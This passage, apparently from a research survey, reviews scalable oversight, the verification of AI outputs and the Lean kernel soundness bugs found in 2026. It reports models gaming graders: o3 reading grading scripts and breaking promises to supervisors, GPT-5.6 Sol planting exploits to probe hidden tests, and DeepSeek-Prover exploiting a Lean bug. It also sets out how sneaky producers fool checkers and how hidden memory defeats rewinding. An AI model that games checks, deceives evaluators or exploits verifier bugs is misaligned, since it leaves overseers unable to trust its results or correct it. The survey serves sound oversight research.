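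Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with general chatbot preferences, using full stories, a newer model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose too. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. The shortened stories alone therefore don't explain the original result.

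The forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen's team. They say that many companies with limited computing power shorten texts this way, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long document. Both claims may be true of some real systems. But the 2024 paper presented its setup as standard practice and mentioned neither choice, so it is weak evidence about how often ordinary training produces misleading models.

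The programming result has held up better. The software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits accounted for most of the effect. They did not rerun that experiment or repeat any of the tests with people.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern from a different training setup. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses got the top satisfaction rating, but on a marketplace benchmark the model used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. The experiment measured the language of the responses, not whether anyone believed a false answer.

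The bugs matter less for estimating how easily people can be fooled. In one setting, evaluators who had the full story accepted about 70% of the model's wrong answers. The worst-case rate W for people working under those conditions is therefore at least that high, whatever led the model to write its arguments. The corrected training run doesn't lower that figure, because it shows only that one producer did not learn to mislead its reward model.

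Nobody has an upper bound on W for human judges, even against producers with a small budget. Such a bound would require an exact description of how a person judges, which does not exist. People may be harder to fool when they have more time, more expertise or a protocol such as debate, in which two models argue opposite sides, but experiments can only provide examples of failure.

### Producers that aim at the grader

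Most of the producers so far found their exploits by chance, but a producer could also act on beliefs about what its grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards proper work, a reward-seeker behaves the same way as a model that is trying to do the task properly.

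To separate them, the researchers gave models false beliefs by training them on thousands of invented articles and memos. One copy of a model was taught, for example, that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. A second copy was taught the reverse. If both copies do what they believe the grader prefers, the model follows the grader over leadership. The documents had to give the two opposite preferences because a model that learns only what the grader likes may reasonably infer that everyone else likes it too.

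They applied this to four stages of a training run for o3, a 2025 reasoning model from OpenAI. The run aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later stages favored the grader more strongly, whether it conflicted with the users, the company's leadership or an invented European law. The balance between those alternatives changed much less. The trend toward the grader was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

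The same method worked on honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model was the more honest of the two when it believed the grader wanted honesty. An evaluator who saw only that condition would conclude that training had improved the model, but the result might not hold when the model believes the grader wants something else.

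Training against reward hacking may not remove this tendency, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants gets full reward, which leaves nothing for training to correct. Training that rewards hacks strengthens the tendency. In a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, up from 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

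This weakens the reassuring finding from the earlier training experiments that producers mostly exploited errors they already made at the start. A producer that reasons about its grader can look for flaws it has never exploited before. In some stages of the o3 run, the model searched for and read the grading script. Højmark and colleagues also cite a test by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol planted exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden test suite. For producers like these, a sample of the starting model's outputs is a poor guide to what a checker will face later.

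### Choosing between research proposals

Checkers do badly on some kinds of work even when nobody is trying to fool them. AI companies hope to automate research on AI safety, which would require models that can tell good research ideas from poor ones. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this ability using proposals for safety research written by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. For each of 92 pairs of proposals, a model has to say which one a researcher preferred.

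The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and the weakest about 41%. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from chance. Fable 5 scored 60% only at its highest reasoning setting, and 48% at its lowest. Some models changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, though they and the researchers were told not to focus on this.

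Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would score 77%. This figure is based on how often other researchers' scores agreed with the recorded preference, so it measures agreement, not correctness. It also applies only to fairly clear cases, because the test includes a pair only if the researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Before discussion and without any filtering, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion.

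Even if every recorded preference were right, a judge with 60% accuracy would shift even odds only to 1.5 to 1, compared with 95 to 1 for the checker in the earlier examples. A developer who used such a judge to pick the best of many proposals would mostly be selecting for the judge's errors and biases.

Experts may still be able to see past good writing. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared research proposals by AI agents with published human papers in the same fields. In a blinded review, experts rated the AI proposals below the papers, and the gap was smallest in presentation and largest in expected success. But nobody had trained those agents to please the reviewers, and expected success is a forecast. As *rTaste* (2026) notes, judgements of a research idea can change once somebody carries it out, so a reliable reference check may require doing the research.

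## Protocols and training methods that aim at soundness for AI outputs

Retraining a checker on known tricks protects it against those tricks, but a producer can look for new ones. Researchers have tried to build checkers that also resist new producers. Some train a checker and a deceptive producer against each other, while others adapt interactive proofs to questions that only a person can settle. These methods differ mainly in what they assume about the producer, and none matches the classical guarantee, which covers every producer unconditionally.

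### Training against a deceptive producer

Training a model only to get right answers can make its work harder to check. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found this with school maths problems. As the model's accuracy rose, its solutions became longer and eventually almost unreadable. People given 45 seconds per solution got worse at telling right ones from wrong ones.

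Their remedy is a prover–verifier game, a format that Cem Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. It uses problems with known answers and runs in rounds:

1. A small language model trains as the checker. It learns to score right solutions above wrong ones, using a mixture of solutions from the original producer and from the producers of earlier rounds.
2. A larger model trains as the producer, by reinforcement learning against the new checker. Its prompt assigns it one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for right solutions that the checker finds convincing. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for wrong solutions that the checker finds convincing.

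Both models then return to their starting state, and only the collected solutions carry over. Each new checker therefore learns from the tricks that fooled earlier ones.

Completeness in this game requires the helpful producer to solve every problem correctly and the checker to accept every solution it gives. Soundness requires the checker to reject every wrong solution from any producer in the same model class as the helpful one. Kirchner and colleagues limited soundness to this class because they wanted to know whether people can trust a system of a given size, architecture and training method. The limit excludes larger models and people who search for bad strings by hand.

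The experiments tested an even weaker property. The researchers trained new sneaky producers against each finished checker, using three reward formulas, and counted the training steps until one found an exploit. This gives a rough estimate of budget-limited soundness, with training steps as the budget. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against checkers with about a hundredth of the producer's computing power. Two of the three attacks could still exploit checkers with a thousandth of the producer's computing power until the fifth round. A checker as large as the producer did not become more robust, perhaps because a sneaky producer can easily simulate the mistakes of a model so similar to it. Kirchner and colleagues say they know of no simple way to test a checker against every sneaky producer in the class.

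The training also helped people judge the helpful producer's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. The sneaky producer's solutions seemed to become harder to judge, because a typical late one contained a single subtle flaw, such as a wrong equation for one phrase of the problem. This finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws, but if it holds, the method also produces a model that is good at misleading people.

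### Separating solving from explaining

The game's helpful producer, which was trained to write checkable solutions, solved about 60% of the test problems, while a model trained only for correct answers solved about 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. They suspect that it arose partly because the model had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it.

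*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* separates solving a problem from making the solution checkable. A solver trains only for right answers and then stays fixed. A second model, the translator, rewrites each of the solver's solutions in a form the checker can follow, and earns reward only if it keeps the solver's answer. A sneaky translator sees the right answer so that it can argue for a wrong one.

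With small models, the solver answered 57.0% of 1,024 test problems correctly. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the whole system scored 56.9%. An ordinary prover–verifier game with similar models scored 22.3%. This gap may overstate the benefit, because the producer in the ordinary game could not reason before writing its proof, which the paper names as another possible main cause.

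The loss of accuracy therefore seems avoidable, but the experiment ran for only two rounds and no people judged the translations, so it does not show that they are easier to check. Splitting the jobs also doesn't correct the solver's mistakes. When the solver is wrong, a faithful translator has to argue for the wrong answer, and the checker still has to catch the error.

### The limits of a single message

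Kirchner and colleagues also prove a theorem about their game. Suppose that, as in an interactive proof, the checker commits to a strategy first and the producer then responds as well as it can. Then neither side can gain by changing its strategy if and only if the checker is complete and sound. But the theorem assumes that the producer can be any deterministic function from problems to solutions, and training real networks isn't guaranteed to reach such an equilibrium.

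Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, trace a further limit of the format to the producer sending only one message before the checker decides. Anil's version of the game links equilibria to valid proofs only under restrictions on the players' strategies. Hammond and Adam-Day relax those restrictions and construct a problem that has a valid proof system, but where an equilibrium of the game may be invalid and a valid system may not be an equilibrium. Even when the game works, one message can prove only claims in NP, while a conversation can prove claims in PSPACE.

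Their alternative lets the checker ask questions over several rounds and scores both players on the checker's worst error over all inputs, instead of its average error. They prove that the approximate equilibria of this game are exactly the valid interactive proofs. Training on a worst-case score is difficult because a finite dataset may not contain the worst input. In their experiments, they used ordinary training methods and examined the worst cases afterwards.

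One experiment used the problem of deciding whether two small graphs are the same apart from their labels. A checker that could ask questions learned to recognize matching graphs almost perfectly, while the one-message game brought no improvement. A good strategy is to pick a random point in one graph and ask the producer for its counterpart in the other, but a checker in the one-message game cannot ask.

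In a harder experiment, GPT-4o-mini had to judge whether a Python program met its description, with GPT-4o as the producer. Half the programs contained an inserted bug, typically a change of about seven characters. Conversation improved accuracy by around 11% over a checker trained alone and reduced the share of programs that the checker misjudged in all ten repeated runs. However, the lone checker also became much more accurate when training sometimes replaced its guess with the true verdict, so a poorly trained baseline may explain part of the gain. Ten runs against one trained producer also provide little evidence about other producers. Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating the method as a guarantee of safety.

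### Human judgement as an oracle

Every game described so far requires training problems with known answers. There are no known answers for whether a new legal contract is acceptable, and the classical theory doesn't apply without an exact definition of a correct output.

Theorists get round this by treating each human judgement as a query to an oracle, which returns answers but whose workings nobody can inspect. The task becomes an exact procedure that includes these queries, such as "ask whether each clause is acceptable, and approve the contract if all of them are". The right output is whatever the procedure would return if a person answered every query. A capable AI system can predict those answers and report a result, which the checker then has to confirm while putting only a few of the queries to people.

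The classical protocols fail when the claim being checked depends on a person's judgement. In the sum-check protocol, the checker detects a false claim by evaluating a polynomial at a random point, but a person's judgement has no formula to evaluate. The theorem IP = PSPACE also does not hold in general for computations with access to an oracle.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) adds a second producer to solve this. In its simplest protocol, producer A writes out the whole computation, including its prediction of each human judgement. Producer B disputes the result by pointing to one step that it says is wrong. The checker examines only that step and, if it is a judgement, asks a person to make it. B wins if the step is wrong, and A wins otherwise. A contract might need 10,000 judgements, but a person makes at most one. The protocol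 is called "doubly efficient" because the honest producer does little more work than solving the problem takes, and the checker does far less.

The guarantee is that an honest A wins against every possible B when the claim is true, and an honest B wins against every possible A, even one with unlimited computing power, when the claim is false. Soundness therefore holds against any dishonest producer, but only if its opponent is honest and capable. If B overlooks the false judgement, or deliberately points to a correct step instead, the false claim passes. If just one of the 10,000 steps were wrong, a checker that picked a step at random would have a one in 10,000 chance of finding it.

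Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope to obtain an honest opponent by training the two models to beat each other, since the rules give an honest model a winning strategy. Chen and colleagues object that this requires two models with equal abilities and the right incentives, and that one of them must turn out to be truthful. This assumption matters even more after training, when people answer no queries and users trust A's output unless B objects.

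Debate may also fail even when one debater is honest, because a dishonest debater can quickly write an argument whose flaw would take the honest one exponentially long to find. Researchers call this the obfuscated argument problem. Doubly-efficient debate avoids it by covering only problems for which a patient person could, in principle, check the whole argument step by step.

People also disagree with one another, so a more elaborate version treats each judgement as a probability, such as a 75% chance that a reviewer finds a study flawed. Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long computation, so the protocol works well only if the final result is not too sensitive to them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a survey of yes-or-no answers, where a few errors barely change the share of people who said yes, but a single error changes whether the number of yes answers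 is odd or even.

### Answers that do not hinge on a few judgements

The protocols that Chen and colleagues published in July 2026 rely on a stronger version of this idea and need no honest opponent. No protocol with a single producer can save the checker much work on all computations that use oracle queries. For example, if the result may depend on any one of 10,000 judgements, a dishonest producer can lie about only that one, and the checker has to repeat almost all the queries to be likely to find the lie.

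They therefore require the computation to be robust. A computation that makes ℓ queries is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most εℓ of the answers change. If a changed answer leads to different later queries, the computation continues with those, and their true answers do not count as changes.

A clear majority vote meets this condition. If 700 of 1,000 reviewers say yes and the rule is "more than half", 199 of them could switch to no without changing the result, so the vote is 0.199-robust. With 501 yes votes, a single switch changes the result. The formal definition requires robustness on every input, so a voting rule fails it if a close vote is possible. Later work requires only that the particular input be robust. Whether the number of yes votes is odd or even is never robust, because a single switch always changes the answer.

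Robustness lets the checker rely on spot checks. The producer supplies a full list of predicted judgements and uses an ordinary interactive proof to show that they lead to the claimed output. If the output is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the judgements must be false. When ε is 0.2, a random sample of 20 judgements misses all the false ones at most about 1.2% of the time. The required sample size depends on ε and does not grow with the length of the list.

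The condition rules out some of the cases that motivate this research. Legal contracts are the main example for both debate and the single-producer protocols, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions of dollars. A single false judgement is enough to approve a contract that should fail because of one bad clause.

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority answer, can make many tasks robust. In the contract example, this helps against careless reviewers but does not reduce the number of judgements the checker needs. Suppose 11 people review each of 100 clauses. A dishonest producer needs to misreport only six of the 1,100 judgements to get a bad clause approved, even if all 11 reviewers would reject it. The checker would have to sample more than 400 judgements to have a 95% chance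 of finding at least one of the six, whereas asking one person about each clause would take only 100.

The spot checks also work only if the producer fixes its list before it learns which entries the checker will sample. In one protocol, the producer commits to the list with short checksums. Soundness then holds even against a producer with unlimited computing power, but the checker's work still grows with the size of the computation. Another protocol uses cryptographic hashes, which save the checker much work but protect only against producers with limited computing power.

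### Rewinding the model

An AI developer runs the producer model on its own machines, so it can save the model's state partway through a conversation and restore it later. Cryptographers normally lack this power over a producer. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses it to replace the producer's commitments.

The model first computes a long record of the computation, encoded so that a few symbols are enough to test it, but does not send the record. The checker asks for one symbol, resets the model to the point where it had just finished the record, and asks for another. The model answers each question without having seen the others, so it cannot adjust its answers to fit them. The checker can therefore treat the record as a written document that nobody can alter, test it, and compare a random sample of the judgements it contains with real ones.

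This protocol requires less work from the checker than the earlier ones. The checker reads the description of the computation once. After that, its running time depends mainly on the lengths of the input and output and on 1/ε, and hardly on the number of steps in the computation. The protocol needs no cryptography, and it is sound even if the producer has unlimited computing power. A dishonest model also gets only one attempt per run, whereas the Fiat–Shamir transformation lets it retry privately.

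The proof assumes that a restored model's reply depends only on the restored state and the new question, so hidden memory breaks the guarantee. A model that can write to a file or contact another computer could record each question, read the record after being restored, and choose a reply that fits what the checker has already asked. It could then make a false claim pass, like a producer in the sum-check protocol that has the random number before it sends its polynomial. The developer therefore has to restore everything the model can write to, which is harder for an agent that browses the web or runs programs than for a model that only returns text.

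Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small classifier that predicts the digit from six visible pixels, and the computation took a majority vote over many random choices of pixels. As the number of votes rose from 256 to 67 million, the checker's median number of oracle queries stayed between 74 and 80, and the chance of accepting a false result was always below one in a trillion. The number of queries hardly changed because the robustness of the votes remained about 0.3. Each random query therefore had at least a 30% chance of exposing a false result, so about 76 queries were enough.

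The efficiency gain was smaller when measured in computing time. The checker became faster than direct evaluation only at around seven million votes, and the producer took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation. But the oracle's answers came from a table, so these timings understate the benefit when each query requires a person or a large model.

The experiment is limited evidence about oversight. The researchers chose images whose votes were clearly robust. They report runs with honest producers only, so the soundness claim rests on the mathematical proof. A majority vote is also an easy case, because with margins this wide a checker could sample roughly 150 votes at random and reach the right result with similar confidence, without any producer. The protocol would be more useful for computations that combine judgements in ways that simple sampling cannot reproduce.

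### Certificates that anyone can check

Rewinding requires control of the producer's machine, and the other protocols require a conversation. Auditors and users might prefer a finished proof that they can check later by themselves. Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, prove that robustness alone does not make this possible. No scheme for robust computations in general can meet all of these conditions:

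- The producer sends a single proof, of any length, and the checker asks no questions.
- Anyone can check the proof with a deterministic procedure and no secret information.
- The checker makes far fewer oracle queries than the computation does.
- The public setup information is much shorter than the input, and preparing it takes no oracle queries.
- Honest producers can always prove true claims and efficient dishonest ones almost never prove false claims, even if they choose the claim after seeing the setup.

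The result holds even for a plain majority vote over Q queries. Roughly speaking, a dishonest producer can run a public, deterministic checker and see which judgements it would examine for a given proof. If the checker examines only a small share of them, the producer has many others to lie about. The formal argument constructs, for any proposed scheme, an oracle with which a dishonest producer has a real chance of success. The argument does not apply to a checker that makes new random choices after it receives the proof.

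Goldwasser and Kalai offer two ways around the obstacle, both based on a standard cryptographic assumption. In one, the checker holds a secret key that conceals which judgements it will examine. Robustness is still necessary, and only someone with the key can check the proof.

In the other, the oracle digitally signs each answer. Anyone can then check the proof without querying the oracle, and even a result that depends on a single answer is safe, because the producer cannot forge a signature. This suits a database, which can sign its replies automatically. When people are the oracle, they must answer and sign every query the computation makes, so the method saves them no effort, whereas in debate a model predicts most of the answers. A signature also shows only where an answer came from, so a signed answer can still be wrong.

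### Checkers that make mistakes, and a stress test

The oracle protocols define the right output by what people would say, so the result is weaker if a person is easily misled about a single clause, even when the protocol is sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list flawed human answers as an open problem. Zhang and colleagues instead treat the person as a checker who sometimes makes mistakes.

In one model, a person accepts a claim only after it passes a series of checks. More checks expose more false claims, but each also gives the person another chance to reject a true one by mistake. In one example, a correctly executed check exposes a false claim at least 80% of the time, and the person carries out each check correctly about 98% of the time. With 2 to 11 checks, the chance of accepting a false claim is then below 10%, and the chance of rejecting a true one is below 20%. These bounds hold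 against every producer only if the assumed rates do too, including against a producer that deliberately presents its evidence in a confusing way. Nobody has yet measured such rates for people.

Language models already serve as checkers without any such bounds. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 as a checker, with the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the producer. For each of 198 graduate-level science questions, Sonnet saw the right answer but had instructions to defend a wrong one for up to 12 rounds of questioning. Haiku, which did not know about the deception, accepted the wrong answer in 12 runs, or 6.1%. In a second test, the instructions also told Sonnet that the checker was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence. Haiku then accepted 18 wrong answers, or 9.1%, though chance could explain the difference.

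These rates are lower bounds on the worst-case rate W, because other producers could do better. The producers tested followed two fixed sets of instructions and were not trained against Haiku. They also had only one attempt per question. Ten independent attempts, each with a 9.1% chance of success, would get a wrong answer accepted about 61% of the time.

The same paper reports higher acceptance rates for wrong answers from a producer that was not trying to deceive. When Sonnet answered these questions honestly, its initial answer was wrong on 47 of them, and Haiku accepted 7 of those answers (15%) unchanged. Honest mistakes probably occur on harder questions, which Haiku also finds harder to check. On 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a more difficult test, Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong initial answers unchanged but only 25% of the right ones, so its approval was, if anything, a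 sign that the answer was wrong. A low success rate for a deceptive producer on one set of questions therefore does not bound the error rate for an honest producer on another.

### What each method assumes about the producer

| Method | Producers that soundness covers | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prover–verifier game (Kirchner and colleagues) | The same model class as the helpful producer, tested with a few trained attackers | Known answers for training |
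| Doubly-efficient debate (Brown-Cohen and colleagues) | Any producer that faces an honest and capable opponent | An argument that people could check step by step |
| Single-producer protocols (Chen and colleagues) | Any producer, or any with limited computing power, depending on the version | A robust computation, or an oracle with a suitable algebraic structure |
| Rewinding (Guan and colleagues) | Any producer whose entire memory the checker can restore | A robust computation |
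| Secret-key proofs (Goldwasser and Kalai) | Producers with limited computing power and no access to the key | A robust computation |
| Signed answers (Goldwasser and Kalai) | Producers with limited computing power, which cannot forge signatures | A source that signs every answer |

A developer can enforce some of these conditions without trusting the model. Keeping a key secret and restoring a machine's full memory are security problems, though restoring memory may be difficult for agents with many tools. Robustness is a property of the task, but it can be hard to confirm in a particular case because a checker that has made only a few queries may not know how close a vote was. An honest opponent in debate is the hardest condition to secure, since developers want oversight largely because they cannot tell whether a capable model is being honest.

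## Proof assistants and scoring programs under pressure in real use

Proof assistants come closer than any other checkers in everyday use to the guarantee that interactive proofs offer. If the logic is consistent and the software has no bugs, no producer can get a false theorem accepted, however much computing power it has. AI companies use proof assistants to confirm new mathematics and as a source of reward in training, so flaws in them are now worth finding, and people working with AI models found many during 2026.

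### How Lean checks a proof

Most of this work involves the proof assistant Lean. A user writes a statement and then a proof, usually as a series of commands called tactics, such as "simplify" or "argue by induction". Tactics are often complicated programs and can have bugs, but they only build a proof term, which spells out every step in a small formal language. A separate program, the kernel, then checks the term. Proof assistants built this way satisfy what *Type Checking in Lean 4* calls the de Bruijn criterion. Users can look for a proof by any method, because the kernel's check doesn't depend on how they found it.

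Lean treats a proof of "A implies B" as a function that turns a proof of A into a proof of B. If f is such a function and a is a proof of A, then f(a) is a proof of B. To check f(a), the kernel confirms that f takes a proof of A and that a is one. If a is anything else, the kernel rejects the expression as ill-typed. A real proof term nests many such steps, and checking them all is most of the kernel's work.

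In a consistent logic, the statement False has no proof. Every statement follows from False, so a producer that gets the kernel to accept a proof of False can prove any theorem with one more step. The accepted proof of False is the bad string from the earlier examples, and one flaw that lets it through raises the worst-case rate W from 0 to 1.

Wrong results can get past a proof assistant in three ways. The kernel may have a bug. The software around the kernel may fail to pass the proof on, or may garble it. Or the kernel may correctly accept a proof of a statement that doesn't mean what its readers think.

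*Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, recommends different checks for honest and malicious proofs, and it counts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. For an honest proof, a user can rely on the editor's tick marks, which appear once the kernel has accepted the proof, and on a list of the axioms the proof depends on. Axioms are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Three are standard, and an unfinished proof adds another to the list.

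Lean's developers recommend a tool called Comparator for checking proofs that might be malicious. The user writes the statement in a trusted file. Comparator builds the untrusted proof in a sandbox, which restricts what the code can do to the computer, and exports the proof term as text. Outside the sandbox, it runs Lean's kernel on that text and checks that the theorem matches the trusted statement. The user still has to trust Lean's logic, the kernel, Comparator, the sandbox and the statement in the trusted file.

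### Failures around the kernel

An earlier case involving a language model shows why such a tool was needed. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-Prover V2 with reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs. *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, May 2025) listed at least three published proofs that exploited a bug in Lean, two of them for problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. The model had used a command that searches for a helpful theorem and leaves a placeholder in the proof. Combined with a particular type mismatch, this triggered the bug, which was in Lean's front end, the part that turns the user's text into a proof term. Lean gave no warning about the placeholder and silently dropped the theorem being proved, so the kernel never checked it. DeepSeek's checking program found no errors and counted the proofs as correct.

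Running the kernel again on the stored proofs would not have caught this, because the theorem wasn't in the file. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, also gave a two-line trick that needs no bug. The first line redefines addition of natural numbers as multiplication. The second proves that 1 + 0 = 0, which is true under the new definition, and Lean's standard tools display the theorem in that form. Rute proposed an official tool that would compare the submitted theorem with a reference statement in a separate file, as Comparator now does.

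In the discussion that followed, the developer of SafeVerify, an unofficial tool of this kind, argued that nobody could reliably train a prover without one, because a model that finds an exploitable bug will use it again. Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, an independent Lean kernel, replied that rechecking everything from scratch is too slow for a training loop. Bailey also thought it was unclear whether the bug had made DeepSeek's model worse or only inflated its reported results. If Bailey is right about the speed, developers may use their weakest checks in training, where the pressure to exploit them is greatest.

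SafeVerify also had a flaw, which let it accept an invalid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, Hanson (January 2026) used Lean's programming features to disguise a negative number as a natural number. Lean's kernel uses fast machine arithmetic for natural numbers and assumes that they are well formed, so it confirmed that the disguised number was neither greater than 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 nor less than or equal to it. Hanson derived the theorem from this contradiction. Another tool for rechecking proofs, lean4checker, also accepted the proof. Comparator rejected it because exporting the number as text and reading it back turned it into an ordinary number.

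SafeVerify's developer fixed the flaw within six hours, but Henrik Böving, who works on Comparator, said that the general problem would remain. Everyday Lean is designed for well-meaning users and takes shortcuts to run faster. Böving considers its weaknesses against hostile users systemic and likely unfixable or very hard to fix. Separate checkers exist for this reason.

### The kernel bugs of 2026

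In March 2026, Stérin reported an attempt to break the kernels themselves. With tips from experts, Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of False in Rocq, another proof assistant, and none in Lean's official kernel. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, argued that the Lean kernels written by other programmers add protection, because a false proof that exploits a bug in one kernel should fail in the others.

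Lean had a clean record until July, when Patrick Hulin, working with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found a bug that let a hostile program make the official kernel accept a proof of False. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, the program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it could already cheat in cruder ways. Comparator runs the two in separate processes, so its users were safe.

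Three days after that release, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda. Lawrence Paulson, who helped create the proof assistant Isabelle, opened a post on the blog Machine Logic, *Why is it all in the kernel?*, with mock excitement at the news, but added that this was no occasion to gloat, since people had found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

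Lean's users define a new kind of object by listing the ways to build it, and the bug was in how the kernel checked some of these definitions. A natural number, for example, is either zero or the successor of another natural number. Definitions can also be nested, as when a tree is defined as a node with a list of smaller trees. To check this definition, the kernel replaces "list of trees" with a temporary type and checks that instead. But some container types have a parameter that isn't used to build their members. That parameter disappears from the temporary type, so the kernel never checked it.

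Kumar's proof had an ill-typed expression in that position. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, the expression tries to read a field from a record of the wrong type. Once the kernel had accepted the definition containing this expression, the rest of the proof could use that definition to derive False.

Bailey's nanoda does check that position, but its older version had an unrelated bug: it did not verify which kind of record a field belonged to. The proof's author had chosen an ill-typed expression that the official kernel would never check and the old nanoda would check and accept.

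On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later, according to the postmortem skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, and released a corrected version the same day. The nanoda bug had been found separately and fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believed the overlap was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that the two bugs were found around the same time because models strong enough to find them had just become available.

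The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* warned that this bug, unlike Hulin's, also defeated Comparator. The malformed definition survives export as text, and the kernel outside the sandbox had the same flaw. Anyone who found the bug could therefore have bypassed the recommended protection against malicious proofs.

The notes for the next full release, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)*, list five soundness problems, including Hulin's and Kumar's. Two of the five affected users of Comparator. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more ways to prove False that the company's internal models had found. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* describes all three as requiring deliberately constructed input, so a mathematician writing ordinary proofs would not run into them.

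One of these bugs came from an attempt to save time. The kernel often has to decide whether two expressions mean the same thing. Its test never accepts two expressions that differ in meaning, but it sometimes rejects two that match. The kernel also kept a record of past answers, and if it had found that x equals y and that y equals z, it treated x and z as equal without testing them. Its answer could therefore depend on which expressions it had compared earlier. An OpenAI agent used this inconsistency to build two different proofs of False.

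### What independent kernels add

De Moura's argument is sound for accidental errors, which two independent kernels are unlikely to share. But a producer that searches for bugs can look for a flaw in each kernel separately and then try to combine them, so the effort of the two searches adds up instead of multiplying. Combining the flaws may be hard or impossible, but the Collatz proof shows that it can work.

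A single flaw can be enough to let a bogus proof pass. The second of OpenAI's three bugs was in how the kernel checks whether an expression is a proposition. If the kernel could not simplify the expression far enough to tell, it treated it as not a proposition instead of rejecting it, which let a proof skip a safeguard. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* records that the same bogus proof also passed nanoda, so two programmers who implement the same rules can evidently make the same mistake.

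| Flaw in the official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameter (Collatz) | Not affected, but an older version accepted the proof through a separate bug | Affected |
| Answers that depend on earlier questions | Rejected both exploits | Not reported |
| Wrong answer about propositions | Accepted the proof | Believed unaffected |
| Memory corruption from an overflowing counter | Not affected | Not reported |

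Lean4lean, the third checker in the table, is derived from the official kernel, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as "not really an independent implementation". Yet it apparently did not have the one bug that nanoda shared, which suggests that whether two programs were written independently is a poor guide to whether they share a particular bug.

Independent kernels make an attack harder but not impossible, and they help only people who keep them up to date. A user who ran the current nanoda beside the official kernel would have caught the Collatz proof in July, but could still have accepted a proof of False in August, before the next repair.

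The number of kernels has grown. In late November 2026, Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that compares them, listed 36 checkers, including one in COBOL and one in TeX, a typesetting language. The site runs each on 97 invalid proofs. Nine checkers accepted at least one, while the official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97. But the test suite includes exploits people had already found and fixed, so a perfect score mainly shows that a checker rejects known exploits.

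The same site provides the best evidence on whether any accepted mathematics relied on the bugs. One of its tests is Mathlib, the large shared library on which most formal mathematics in Lean depends. The repaired official kernel and nanoda both still accept it. If a theorem in the library had relied on one of the repaired bugs, at least the repaired official kernel would have rejected it. This evidence covers only known bugs and excludes the many proofs outside the library, including most of those written by AI.

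### Compiled code and a verified zlib

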